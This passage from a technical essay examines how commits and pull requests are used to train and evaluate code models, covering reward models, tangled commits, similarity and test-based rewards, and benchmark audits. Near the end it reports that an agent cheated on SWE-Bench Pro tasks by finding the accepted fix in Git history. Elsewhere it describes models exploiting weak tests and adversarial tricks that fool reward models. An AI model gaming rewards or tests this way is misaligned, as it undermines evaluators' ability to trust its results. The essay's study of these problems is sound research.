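Paul and colleagues then removed parts of the recipe for the 8B model. Dropping the λ and μ terms lowered overall accuracy by 2.6 points, and also skipping the general stage lowered it by another 2.1. Training without naming the criterion lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. A model trained on only 50,000 code pairs from all eight programming languages reached 85.3 percent, so the remaining 300,000 or so added 4.5 points. With 50,000 pairs in Python alone, accuracy fell to 78.6 percent.

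The researchers also trained models on one criterion at a time. The readability result is the most informative about commits, because commits appear to be the only source of readability pairs in the training data. The model trained on those pairs alone got 71.1 percent of the readability tests right, compared with 86.1 percent for the full 8B model and 75.1 percent for Skywork's general-purpose model. The researchers attribute the full model's advantage to positive transfer between criteria. They did not train a model on everything except the commits, which would have shown what the commits add to the other 64 percent of the data.

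### Testing on commits that others selected

The split by date and repository keeps any one project from appearing in both the training and test sets, but both sets went through the same language-model filtering. These filtered commit pairs make up most of the benchmark for memory use, readability and security. The correctness and speed scores depend less on commits, though several of the contest datasets behind them also supplied training pairs.

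Readability offers the clearest check because the benchmark includes 128 readability pairs from NoFunEval, which Singhal and colleagues published in 2024 to test code on qualities other than correctness. Like Themis's own pairs, these are human fixes from GitHub commits, but the static analyser CodeQL verified them. Themis 32B scores the newer version higher in 90.2 percent of Themis's own readability pairs and in 59.4 percent (76 of 128) of NoFunEval's. Guessing would get 64 of the NoFunEval pairs right on average, and Themis 0.6B got 84.

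NoFunEval's readability pairs, drawn from commits that the Themis team did not select, are hard for other models too. Athene drops from 77.5 percent on the Themis commits to 53.9 percent on NoFunEval. Themis 32B still leads Athene, but its lead shrinks from about 13 points on the Themis commits to about 5 on NoFunEval, or seven pairs.

The results are stronger for memory use and security. Themis 32B got 33 of NoFunEval's 37 memory pairs right, and Athene got 26. On 173 security pairs from CodePrefBench, Themis scored 96.0 percent and Athene 80.9 percent. But a language model wrote the repaired versions in those security pairs, and the Themis training data included many machine-written repairs of the same kind.

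Length could be a simpler explanation for part of the accuracy on commits. Fixes often add checks, as the fix to `average` did, so always choosing the longer file might do much better than guessing. Paul and colleagues do not report this baseline.

### Whose preference survives the filters

A commit enters the data only if a programmer made the change, the project accepted it and several language models judged it favorably. Accuracy on the commit pairs therefore measures how often a reward model agrees with human decisions that other models also judged favorably. A change that maintainers accepted because of information missing from the models' input is likely to be absent from both the training data and the test.

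The commit that restored `xs` would probably be missing. A language model that sees only the two files and a short message would have good reason to rate the change low for readability, because a cryptic name replaces a descriptive one. The model can't see the program that relied on the old name, which is in somebody else's repository.

Paul and colleagues' rating scale covers both whether a commit has a single purpose and whether the change is good. A focused change gets a 1 if the model rates it as making the code worse. If they had used the models to rate only purpose, they would still have removed the mixed commits, but would have left the judgment of quality to the people who accepted the change.

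The argument for letting models judge quality is that they catch mistakes. Suppose the newer version is better in 80 percent of accepted changes, and the panel of models also judges correctly 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. The maintainers and the panel are then both right in 64 percent of cases and both wrong in 4 percent, so 94 percent of the pairs they agree on have the correct label.

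Now suppose the models share a misconception about one kind of code and correctly judge only 20 percent of changes to that code. The maintainers and the panel are both right in 16 percent of cases and both wrong in another 16 percent, so half of the surviving labels are wrong, even though the maintainers are as reliable as before. Adding more models with the same misconception would not help.

The panel is more trustworthy on some criteria than on others. In the CodePrefBench study, developers did worse than the best models on speed and security, and researchers can check both with measurements or analysers. They have no comparable check for readability, which depends on whether the people who work on the code find it readable. An analyser can find unused variables, but it cannot determine whether a team should prefer one long function to three short ones. If the panel overrules a maintainer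 on such a choice, the data no longer captures the maintainer's preference, as it was supposed to.

If the final vote sets the label, as *Themis-Git-Commits* describes, then people supply the two versions and language models' votes determine which one is preferred. Paul and colleagues do not report how often the vote went against the commit, which would show how often the procedure overrides human judgement. It would also help to test the reward models on merged commits that the panel rejected, which other researchers could do because the pool of merged commits is public.

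### Ranking solutions and resisting tricks

Developers use reward models mainly to train other models or to choose among their answers. Paul and colleagues tested how well their reward models choose among answers, but did not use them to train a code-writing model. They collected 40 machine-written solutions to each of a set of programming contest problems, scored the solutions by running tests, and had the reward models rank them. The correlation between Themis 32B's ranking and the test results was about 0.5. Themis 8B did about as well as CodeScaler 8B, a reward model that specialises in correctness. This experiment leaves out the other four criteria, and it uses self-contained programs, for which a trainer could run tests instead of using a reward model.

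Another test used pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered with tricks meant to fool a judge. Themis 32B chose the correct program 81 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the programming language, Themis 8B 72 to 75 percent, and Athene 52 to 54 percent. Even Themis 32B was wrong nearly one time in five. Such errors matter more in reinforcement learning than in a fixed benchmark, because a model trained to get high scores tends to find the tricks that earn them.

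## Commits that mix several changes

The squashed commit that fixed `average` contains a guard, a rename and a test, and a preference pair made from it gives all three a single label. Researchers call commits that mix changes made for different purposes "tangled commits". Several of the filters used to build the Themis data are meant to exclude them.

In the function's own file, the commit removes two lines and adds four. Only two of these six lines, `if not values:` and the `raise` line beneath it, stop the crash. The other four are the old and new versions of two lines, which differ only in the variable's name. The line `if not values:` is part of both the fix and the rename, since it tests for an empty list and uses the new name.

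The label "better" applies to all of these changes at once. DPO compares the probabilities that a model gives to the two versions, and each probability is the product of its token probabilities, so training favours the new name along with the guard. A reward model only has to score the new version higher, and it can do so based on the guard, the name or the extra length. Over many pairs, it learns to give higher scores to whatever usually distinguishes newer versions from older ones. If programmers replace short names with descriptive ones more often than the reverse, it learns to score `values` above `xs`, even if no maintainer cared about the name.

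### How common tangling is

Herzig and Zeller (2013), in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, checked more than 7,000 commits from five open-source Java projects by hand. They classified a commit as tangled or single-purpose only when they had no doubt. Of the 3,047 commits that fixed bugs, they classified 298 as tangled and 251 as single-purpose, and could not decide on the other 2,498. Depending on the project, at least 7 to 20 percent of bug fixes were tangled. Across all five projects, the true share could be anywhere between 10 and 92 percent.

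Tangling distorts bug data because researchers often count a file as buggy whenever a bug fix touches it. A tangled commit therefore raises the bug count of files that its author only tidied. Herzig and Zeller used a program to split the tangled commits, then recounted the bugs in each file. On average, at least 16.6 percent of files had been linked to the wrong number of bugs, and between 6 and 50 percent of the files ranked as most bug-prone did not belong in that group. The program made mistakes, so these figures are approximate.

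A follow-up paper, *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models* (Herzig, Just and Zeller, 2016), found that the errors made little difference to models that predict only whether a file has any bugs. Models that predict how many bugs a file has did improve when the researchers split the commits first. Preference data may behave similarly. A tangled commit can still be good evidence that the new version is better overall, even if it is poor evidence of which part made it better.

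### Which lines fix the bug

For *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) recruited researchers and programmers to label all 289,904 changed lines in 3,498 commits from 28 Java projects. Earlier work had confirmed by hand that each commit fixed a bug. Four people independently labelled each line as part of the fix, a test, documentation, whitespace, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) or an unrelated improvement. A label counted as the consensus if at least three of the four chose it. To become co-authors, recruits had to label at least 200 commits and match the consensus on at least 70 percent of lines, and 45 did so.

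The paper's abstract estimates that 17 to 32 percent of all changes in bug-fixing commits help fix the bug. For production code (the program itself, without its tests and examples), the estimate is 66 to 87 percent. The abstract also reports active disagreement over about 11 percent of lines. The results section gives somewhat higher ranges, 22 to 38 percent for all lines and 69 to 93 percent for production code, with no consensus on 8.9 percent of all lines and 14.3 percent of production lines. The upper ends of these ranges count every disputed line as part of the fix.

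The two ranges differ so much because half of the changed lines were outside production code. Most of those lines were tests, and the labellers marked hardly any of them as part of the fix. The table scales the paper's counts to a commit with 100 changed lines, which is close to the average of 83.

| Label | All files | Production code only |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the fix | 25 | 25 |
| Tests | 40 | 0 |
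| Documentation and comments | 14 | 11 |
| Whitespace, refactoring and other changes outside the fix | 12 | 7 |
| Disputed | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

If training gives each changed line equal credit, the fix gets 25 percent of the credit and the tests get 40. If the trainer drops everything outside production code, the fix's share doubles to about half. Dropping comments and whitespace as well leaves about 35 lines: 25 from the fix, 7 disputed ones and 3 or 4 others. The fix then gets 70 percent of the credit, or 90 percent if the disputed lines belong to it. A script can do this filtering from file paths and syntax with very little computation.

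In the median commit, 75 percent of the changed production lines belong to the fix. The share is 49 percent when the lines from all commits are pooled, because some commits contain very few fix lines. The pooled share is more useful for imitation learning, which trains on every token, but the median is more useful for training a reward model, because each pair counts once regardless of file length.

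Whitespace is sometimes part of a fix. Without the rename, the contributor could have inverted the guard, writing `if xs:` with the old `return` line indented beneath it. That line would differ only in its leading spaces, but it would run only when the list isn't empty. Herbold and colleagues found the same pattern in Java, where a fix wraps an existing call in a check. Most labellers counted the moved line as part of the fix, but a filter that ignores whitespace would discard that line.

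Careless labelling explains only some of the disputed lines. Herbold and colleagues estimated how many lines would lack a consensus because of random slips, and the actual number was higher. The most common splits were two votes for "part of the fix" against two for refactoring or for an unrelated improvement. Some of these lines may have no right answer, and a trainer who picks one anyway adds noise that relabelling will not remove.

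### Tests and documentation

Herbold and colleagues call tangling benign if it doesn't harm the research that uses the data, and note that adding a test with a fix is good practice. For research on automatic program repair, they treat only refactorings and unrelated improvements in production code as a problem. These affect 12 to 35 percent of the bugs in their data, depending on how one counts the disputed lines and how well software can detect refactorings.

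Whether a test is noise depends on what the model is trained to judge. For a reward model that judges whether a function is correct, 40 lines of tests are a distraction and may teach it that longer changes are better. A model that judges whole contributions as a maintainer would needs the tests in its training data, because many maintainers would refuse a fix without one. In the example, the test also reflects the reviewer's request for an exception.

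Documentation is harder to classify. If a comment describes the function's new behaviour, the maintainer probably wanted it, but a typo corrected elsewhere in the file is unrelated to issue 41. Herbold and colleagues leave open how many of the test and documentation changes in their data relate to the fix. Until someone measures this, deleting all of these changes would discard some real preferences, while keeping them all would treat unrelated tidying as part of the fix.

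### Keeping only small commits

The simplest remedy for tangling in production code is to keep only small commits. BugsJS, a collection of JavaScript bugs, accepts a fix only if it touches at most three files, changes at most 50 lines and includes no refactoring or unrelated improvement. The size limit probably does less to keep such data clean than the ban on unrelated changes, because Herbold and colleagues found only very weak correlations between the number of lines a commit changes and the share of those lines that belong to the fix.

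A stricter rule counts only commits that change exactly one method (a function that belongs to a class), on the reasoning that a bug fixed by changing a single method must have been in that method. In *The Repeat Offenders*, Friesen, Morton-Salmon and colleagues (2025) measured how much data this rule discards, using 691,610 methods from 92 Java projects. They found 9,219 methods with at least one bug fix when they accepted commits that changed up to five methods, but only 2,991 when they required exactly one, a loss of two-thirds. Methods with more than one fix fell from 1,195 to 287, partly because at least two separate fixes had to pass the rule. The rule also doesn't exclude commits that mix several changes within one method. If the commit that fixed `average` had not included a test, it would pass even though it also contains the rename.

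These losses affect some kinds of work more than others. Herzig and Zeller cite research by Hindle and others, who found that large commits often change a program's architecture and are more likely to improve working code than to fix bugs. Training only on small commits therefore gives a model few examples of how maintainers want a program divided into parts, or of features that span many files. Friesen and colleagues found that methods with repeated fixes were larger, more complex and less readable from the start than other methods, so the one-method rule also removes much of the evidence about difficult code.

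The filter can select the wrong examples of renames. A programmer who renames a parameter and updates every call that uses the old name has to change many files, so the filter discards the commit. It keeps a commit that renames the parameter in one file without updating the callers, which is what caused trouble in `average`. If the code after each remaining commit is labeled "better", the model learns only from the careless renames.

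The filter will also remove more history from projects that squash every pull request than from projects that keep each commit. A trainer can sometimes recover the smaller commits from GitHub, but these follow the order in which the contributor worked and may not separate the changes by purpose. In the example, the first commit already contained the guard, the rename and the test.

### Splitting by program structure

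A trainer can keep tangled commits by splitting them, which researchers call untangling. Herzig and Zeller's program starts with each change in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that seem most closely related. The program bases this on how far apart the changes are, whether they use the same variables, whether one method calls the other, and whether the files have often changed together before. It put about 80 percent of changes in the right group when commits mixed two tasks, and 58 percent when they mixed four. The researchers set the number of groups in advance, but a trainer usually would not know that number.

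Later methods use graphs. Flexeme links statements that depend on each other across the old and new versions, then clusters them. SmartCommit links blocks of adjacent changed lines, divides the graph into groups and lets the developer adjust the result. UTANGO uses a neural network to represent each statement by its surroundings in the graph before clustering, and HD-GNN adds links between larger units of the program. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (Hou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods with language models. The table gives the share of changed statements that each method put in the right group.

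| Method | C# commits | Java commits |
|---|---|---|
| Flexeme | 34% | – |
| SmartCommit | – | 30% |
| UTANGO | 46% | 34% |
| HD-GNN | 50% | 38% |
| One language model, prompted once | 60% | 59% |
| ColaUntangle (Hou and colleagues) | 72% | 69% |

Structural methods have trouble grouping changes that serve one purpose but don't depend on each other in the code. In one commit from the search engine Elasticsearch, three edits to a test create an index, query it and delete it. The edits are in separate loops and share no variables, so a dependency graph doesn't connect them. Hou and colleagues checked 734 commits from two C# projects by hand and found related changes with no such link in 71 percent of the commits from one project and 62 percent from the other. About a third of the commits in each project were tangled.

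In `average`, relying on structure causes the opposite error. A method that follows variables would group the guard with the rename, because both involve the same variable in the same few lines.

### Splitting with language models

ColaUntangle gives the commit to two copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3. One looks for dependencies in the code and the other for connections in meaning. A third copy combines their answers, and the three exchange objections for up to three rounds. This takes about 72 seconds per commit, so processing the 28 million single-file commits in the Themis pool one at a time would take about 64 years. A trainer would have to process many commits in parallel or select a subset first.

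The test commits make the task easier than it is in practice. Each one combines several single-purpose commits, so that the right answer is known, and each method has to recover the originals. Changes that programmers once committed separately rarely share a line, unlike the guard and the rename, which share `if not values:`. The language models may also have seen the original commits in training, because the projects are public and well known.

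Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, also object to this kind of test, because the developers' original commits are only one reasonable way to divide the work, and matching them does not guarantee that the program runs after each step. They used five methods to split 131 large changes, all written by a coding agent using Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the four existing methods, between 20.6 and 37.4 percent of the resulting histories contained at least one version too broken for the testing tool to load its tests.

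RucTangle asks an agent to split a change into an ordered series of commits, then checks each version. If a check fails, it reorders the commits, asks the agent to revise them, and as a last resort merges neighbouring ones. All 131 histories passed, with a median of eight commits each, and splitting a change took 276 seconds on average. These checks matter for preference data because each version in a split history would be labelled better than the one before it, so a version that cannot run would teach the model to prefer broken code.

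Jiang and colleagues also tested whether split histories help agents repair changes that broke existing tests. With RucTangle's histories, Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate rose from 26.9 to 31.3 percent and Nemotron's from 30.8 to 36.0 percent. Of the four other models, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. The agents also received the result of an automatic search for the commit that broke the tests, so the split histories may account for only part of the gain.

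### Labelling lines with language models

A trainer could instead have a language model label each line, as Herbold's volunteers did, and give credit only to the lines that belong to the fix. *Agentic Repository Mining* (Härtel, 2026) tested such labeling on 212 of Herbold's lines with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Some runs used a single prompt that contained the surrounding diff, and others used an agent that could explore the whole repository. Accuracy ranged from 46 to 58 percent, while always answering "test" would have scored 37 percent. The agents did no better than the single prompts.

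Part of the shortfall comes from the 42 lines on which the volunteers reached no consensus. The correct answer for these was "unclear", which the models almost never gave. One Claude agent never gave it, so its 119 correct answers were all among the other 170 lines, of which it got 70 percent right.

Härtel also examined 34 of the lines on which at least two of the model setups disagreed with the volunteers' label. The instructions were ambiguous in 18 cases, the original label needed changing in 7, and the models were clearly wrong in only 6. The remaining 3 were unresolved. The instructions were often unclear about whether a test that verifies the fix counts as part of the fix. Newer models would probably score higher, but the ambiguity would remain until someone decides what the labels are for.

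Agents can label data at a modest price. The most expensive agent cost an average of 8.5 cents per item across four different labelling tasks. At that rate, labelling all of Herbold's lines once would cost about $25,000.

### What a perfect split would leave open

Even a perfect split shows only which lines belong together. The maintainer accepted the whole bundle but may not have wanted every part of it. Suppose the guard is worth 3 to the maintainer, the test 1 and the rename −1, and that these values add up. The bundle is then worth 3, and by the formula for two options the maintainer accepts it 95 percent of the time. The maintainer would accept the rename alone only 27 percent of the time. Splitting the merged commit produces three pairs, each labeled "better", and the label on the rename is wrong.

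In the example, the partial revert corrects this, because the maintainer deliberately chose the resulting version, which keeps the guard and restores the old name. Most bundles are never partially reverted. A trainer could still estimate how much maintainers value a typical rename by comparing many bundles with and without one, but this requires rejected bundles as well as accepted ones, and the main history contains only the accepted ones.

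## Merged pull requests as examples and as a source of reward

Most training on pull requests uses only the accepted ones. A merged pull request usually holds more than a commit does, because it has a description, often a link to an issue, and often new tests. Trainers use this material in three ways. They can train a model to predict the accepted change from its description, reward it for writing something similar to the accepted patch, or reward it for writing any code that passes the accepted tests. (A patch is a diff that a program can apply to the files.)

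### Predicting the accepted change

*Seed-Coder* describes a large-scale example of prediction, in which ByteDance's team trained a model on 74 million commits. The team added the commits late in pretraining, after the model had learned from ordinary source files. The only descriptions of the changes were commit messages, which are often terse.

Pull requests give a fuller description, but most need to be discarded before use. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, collected 16.4 million pull requests from 274,000 GitHub repositories and kept 18.6 percent of them in a dataset called Clean-PR.

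| Category | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No changes to core source files | 6.2 million | 38.1% |
| Suspected bot activity | 4.1 million | 25.1% |
| Not merged or not approved | 4.0 million | 24.5% |
| Empty original file or empty diff | 2.2 million | 13.7% |
| Patch failed validation | 0.7 million | 4.1% |
| Clean | 3.1 million | 18.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a pull request can have several of these problems at once.

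A standard diff locates each edit by line number, and language models often get line numbers wrong, so Zhu and colleagues rewrote every change as search-and-replace blocks. Each block contains a passage of old code, just long enough to occur only once in the file, and the new code that replaces it. To validate each example, a program applied the original patch to the old files to get the new ones, derived the blocks, and then applied the blocks to the old files. If the result differed from the new files by even one character, the researchers dropped the example. This check confirms that the model trains on what the maintainer merged, but not that the change was good, so the rename in `average` would pass.

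Contributors often write little more than "Fixes #41" in a pull request, so Zhu and colleagues added the titles and descriptions of linked issues. For the training set, they kept only pull requests that changed at most five core source files, and took no more than 2,000 from any repository. This left 2.0 million pull requests in 12 programming languages, or 17.7 billion tokens.

The Clean-PR paper tests its data with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. The model reads an issue and the project's code, then writes a patch, and the project's tests check whether the patch resolves the issue. SWE-bench Lite has 300 issues, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 that people screened for fairness. Clean-PR leaves out every repository that appears in the benchmark.

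| Training | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Fine-tuning on issue-solving steps only | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| Conventional pull request data, then fine-tuning | 15.7% | 20.4% |
| Clean-PR, Python only, then fine-tuning | 22.3% | 27.8% |
| Clean-PR, all languages, then fine-tuning | 24.3% | 30.6% |

Clean-PR raised the score on Verified by 13 points over fine-tuning alone, while a conventional dataset of almost the same size raised it by less than 3. The Python part of Clean-PR also beat the conventional data with less than a quarter of the tokens, so the preparation of the data mattered more than its volume. With the Python data, switching back to ordinary diffs lowered the Verified score by 3.4 points, and leaving out the linked issues lowered it by 2.1. All of these versions used merged changes, so the comparison doesn't show how much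 the maintainers' approval contributed.

Accepted changes also don't record decisions to leave a file alone. An early version of SWE-RL, another system trained on pull requests, edited every file it was shown. Zhu and colleagues dealt with this during fine-tuning by adding irrelevant files and code that should be left unchanged. That raised the score on Verified from 27.4 to 30.6 percent.

### Rewarding similarity to the accepted patch

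Prediction trains a model to reproduce the accepted patch token by token. With reinforcement learning, the model can instead reason about the problem and write its own patch, which then needs a score. SWE-RL, which Meta's researchers published in February 2025, gets this score by comparing the text of the model's patch with the accepted one:

reward = −1, if the answer is not in the required format

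reward = 2M / T, otherwise

T is the total number of characters in the two patches, and M is the number of characters that match. The formula comes from *difflib*, a standard Python module. According to its documentation, *difflib* finds the longest stretch of text that both sequences contain, then repeats the search to its left and right. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

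The researchers gathered code from 4.6 million repositories and filtered the merged pull requests down to about 11 million. For reinforcement learning, they selected 273,000 that changed source code and were linked to an issue describing a bug. The method needs no tests, so they didn't have to install and run thousands of old projects.

A short calculation shows what the reward punishes. Leave the rename in `average` aside, and suppose the maintainer merged this guard:

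```python
    if not xs:
        raise ValueError("empty list")
```

A model might write `if len(xs) == 0:` as the first line instead, which does the same thing for any list. Without indentation, the accepted line has 10 characters and the model's line has 16, so T is 26. The longest shared stretch is `if` and the space after it (3 characters). To the right of that, both lines contain `xs` (2), an `n` before it (1) and a colon after it (1). M is therefore 7, and the reward is 2 × 7 / 26, or 0.54.

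Now suppose the model writes `if xs:`, which raises the error for every list except an empty one. All 6 of its characters match characters in the accepted line. T is 16, and the reward is 2 × 6 / 16, or 0.75. The second line of the guard raises all the scores because the patches share it, but the order stays the same:

| Model's guard, both lines | Behaviour | Similarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| `if not xs:` and the `raise` line | The accepted patch | 1.00 |
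| `if xs:` and the `raise` line | Fails on every ordinary list | 0.96 |
| `if len(xs) == 0:` and the `raise` line | Same as the accepted patch | 0.89 |
| `if not xs:` and `return 0` | The version the reviewer rejected | 0.64 |

(The last score would be 0.62 if the tool received the two texts in the opposite order. The Python documentation warns that order can matter.)

The reward thus ranks a patch that breaks the function above one that works. Even the small gap between 0.96 and 0.89 matters, because SWE-RL uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt relative to the model's other attempts at the same task. When those attempts differ only slightly, small gaps still determine which ones training makes more likely. The reward matches the reviewer's preference by ranking the version that returns zero last, but it can't distinguish that preference from an arbitrary choice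 between `not xs` and `len(xs) == 0`.

Despite this flaw, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Meta's researchers trained with this method resolved 41.0 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, then the best reported result for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. That score came from writing hundreds of candidate patches for each issue and running tests to choose one. The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated worked solutions based on pull requests. Given the right files and one attempt at each issue, the model trained with reinforcement learning repaired 34.8 percent and the fine-tuned model 29.6 percent. On five other kinds of task, including mathematics and general language understanding, reinforcement learning improved the original model, while supervised fine-tuning made it worse on average.

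Models have improved a great deal since then. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0 percent on the same benchmark. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used tests as the reward to train a model of only 4 billion parameters, raising its score from 47.4 to 65.0 percent.

A trainer can penalize a patch less for being worded differently by having a language model compare the meaning of two patches instead of their characters. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tried both and got better repairs by comparing meaning. Character similarity was an unreliable guide below 0.5, and a correct fix that takes a different approach may well score that low. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and recommends tests as the main reward whenever a project has them, with similarity only as a supplement.

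### Rewarding code that passes the accepted tests

To use tests as a reward, researchers restore the project to its state before the merge and give the model the issue, but not the pull request's tests. The model's patch gets a reward of 1 if it passes the new tests without breaking any that passed before, and 0 otherwise. If the fix is to check for an empty list, both `if not xs:` and `if len(xs) == 0:` would get 1, and `if xs:` would get 0.

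The version that returns zero would also get a reward of 0, although it resolves issue 41 as written. The reviewer asked for the exception in a later comment, so the model would lose the reward for not following a preference it was never shown.

OpenAI found this problem in many of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that researchers built from the history of real projects in much the same way. It published the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could read the project's code and run its tests then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the public tasks. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed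 each flagged task, and their verdicts gave a total of 249, or 34.1 percent. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

The auditors found four main faults:

- tests that require implementation details missing from the instructions
- instructions that leave out behaviour the tests check
- tests that cover too little, so incomplete fixes pass
- instructions that point to the wrong behaviour

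OpenAI attributes the overly strict tests to their original purpose. A contributor writes a test to check one change, usually with the finished code at hand. If that code defines a class called `ListError`, the test may import it by name, and every solution that uses another name fails. This caused no problem in the original project, since there was only one solution to check. The contributor and the maintainers may also have settled the details in discussion, so nobody needed to write them into the issue.

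OpenAI has some interest in this result, because its models are scored on the benchmark and broken tasks would excuse their failures, but other evidence supports it. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole benchmark, classifies 15 to 24 percent of the tasks as unsolvable, some because the tests required exact class names. OpenAI's earlier audit, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. It found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, and 35.5 percent had tests that enforced particular implementation details. Because the audit covered only hard problems, the share of faulty problems in all of SWE-bench Verified is probably lower.

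A broken task can also be too easy. The best models had reached 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro by the time of the audit. If 27.4 percent of the tasks were broken, only 72.6 percent were sound, so these models must have passed some broken tasks. They may have submitted incomplete fixes that weak tests accepted, guessed the missing details, or reproduced the original code from their training data.

### The same faults in training sets

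Faulty tests in a benchmark produce misleading scores, but in a training set they also change what the model learns. Several teams have built training sets from pull requests in the same way as these benchmarks. As in the benchmarks, they usually include a pull request only if its new tests fail on the old code and pass on the accepted fix. This check doesn't cover other correct fixes.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited one such set, SWE-Gym. They had language models look for test conditions that might reject correct code. For each suspicious condition, a coding agent wrote a different fix that followed the issue, and the researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected that fix. They found such errors in 55 percent of the 2,001 tasks they judged. Running the fixes gives stronger evidence than a language model's opinion,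 but language models still decided whether each fix was reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 flagged conditions without seeing the verdicts and both agreed with 33, so the true share may be lower.

The faulty tests were concentrated in tasks that looked hard. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74 percent of those that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. Trainers often discard tasks that a model never solves. This removes many faulty tasks but barely affects what the model learns, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task and gets no signal when all of them score 0. The harmful tasks are those where some attempts pass for the wrong reason. They made up about a sixth of the sample and supplied about a fifth of the comparisons that the model could learn from.

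One task comes from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The issue asks the developers to deprecate an old way of passing in data, which means warning users to stop relying on it. The hidden test requires the exact sentence that the project's developers later wrote for this warning. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the developers' sentence, and four others failed only because of their wording. Training then made the developers' sentence more likely, although nothing in the issue called for it.

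In a task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing, the hidden test also checks a feature that the issue doesn't mention. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 made the requested change but earned no reward. The only attempt that earned a reward went beyond the request. A model trained on many such tasks could learn to make changes that nobody asked for.

Tests can also be too weak. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different patches that passed and found that at least 26 percent were wrong because they broke existing behaviour that the tests didn't cover. Liu, Wang and colleagues examined 17,861 tasks from three other collections, all of which had passed the usual entry check. In 30 percent of them, a plausible but wrong patch earned the full reward. They also rewrote the issues of 1,233 tasks to add missing behaviour that the tests required.

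Both teams then tested whether better tasks produce better models. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, with three runs for each set. On problems from SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 62.6 percent after training on the audited tasks and 60.2 percent after training on the original ones. On a revised SWE-Bench Pro, the scores were 56.2 and 53.5 percent. The model had scored 53.8 percent on that benchmark before this training, so the original tasks did not improve it. The gains from auditing are modest, and the scores of individual runs overlapped between the two groups on each benchmark.

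The evidence on whether strengthening weak tests helps is mixed. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with stricter ones. The copy with stricter tests reached 59.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified after 200 training steps, while the other had not exceeded 55.5 percent after 350, though they ran each version only once. Zhang and colleagues found no clear benefit, but their new tests covered only about a quarter of the tasks and caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches. The results may differ because Liu, Wang and colleagues selected tasks with weak tests and strengthened the tests for every task.

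Stricter tests can bring back the problem of hidden requirements. The review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that added tests to SWE-bench Verified. The project's researchers checked all 500 tasks and found 53 where the new tests depended on particular behaviour of the accepted patch. They had to revise or remove those tests.

If researchers restore an old state of a project but leave the later commits in the Git folder, an agent can earn the reward by looking up the accepted fix. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave an agent access to the history and the internet during 60 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks. It cheated in 19, mostly by finding the accepted commit in Git. They removed the later history and blocked the network for both training and testing.

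### Competence and taste

The three methods teach different mixtures of competence at the task and the maintainers' taste. Prediction teaches both without separating them, as with the guard and the rename in `average`. Similarity rewards do much the same, but give partial credit to a patch that partly matches. An attempt that renames `xs` to `values` would match more of the merged text and score higher, even though the rename later caused trouble.

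Rewarding a model for passing tests mostly teaches it competence. A test that calls `average([])` gives the same result whatever the variable is called and however hard the function is to read. Tests reflect taste only where their writer happened to fix a detail, such as the type of exception or the wording of a warning. The maintainers may well have wanted these details, but a model often can't work them out from the issue or the surrounding code, so the reward teaches it to guess or to remember. Zhang and colleagues sensibly don't count a requirement as an error if a model could infer it from the repository, as it could with a naming convention.

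As models improve, tests also distinguish between fewer of their answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised the benchmark after the audit, and the best agents now solve up to 99.4 percent of its 642 tasks. When every attempt at a task passes, the task gives GRPO no training signal, even if a maintainer would merge only one of the attempts. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as models become more capable. Besides using tests, that team scores the visible parts of websites against written criteria and judges everyday work with agents by users' reactions. These methods can cover qualities that tests miss.

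None of the three methods uses the alternatives people rejected. Zhu and colleagues discarded the 4 million pull requests that maintainers had not merged or approved, SWE-RL trained only on merged ones, and the tests in SWE-Gym come from pull requests that resolved an issue. Reinforcement learning compares better and worse attempts, but the model wrote all of them and no maintainer has seen them. Training on the history of `average` with these methods would leave out the contributor's first version and the reviewer's objection to it.

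## What acceptance and rejection of a pull request measure

Pull requests that maintainers rejected could show a model what people did not want. A trainer could label merged pull requests as accepted and those closed without merging as rejected, then train a reward model to tell them apart. The labels are useful only if the decision was about the code and another maintainer would usually have made the same one.

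### Asking maintainers to decide again

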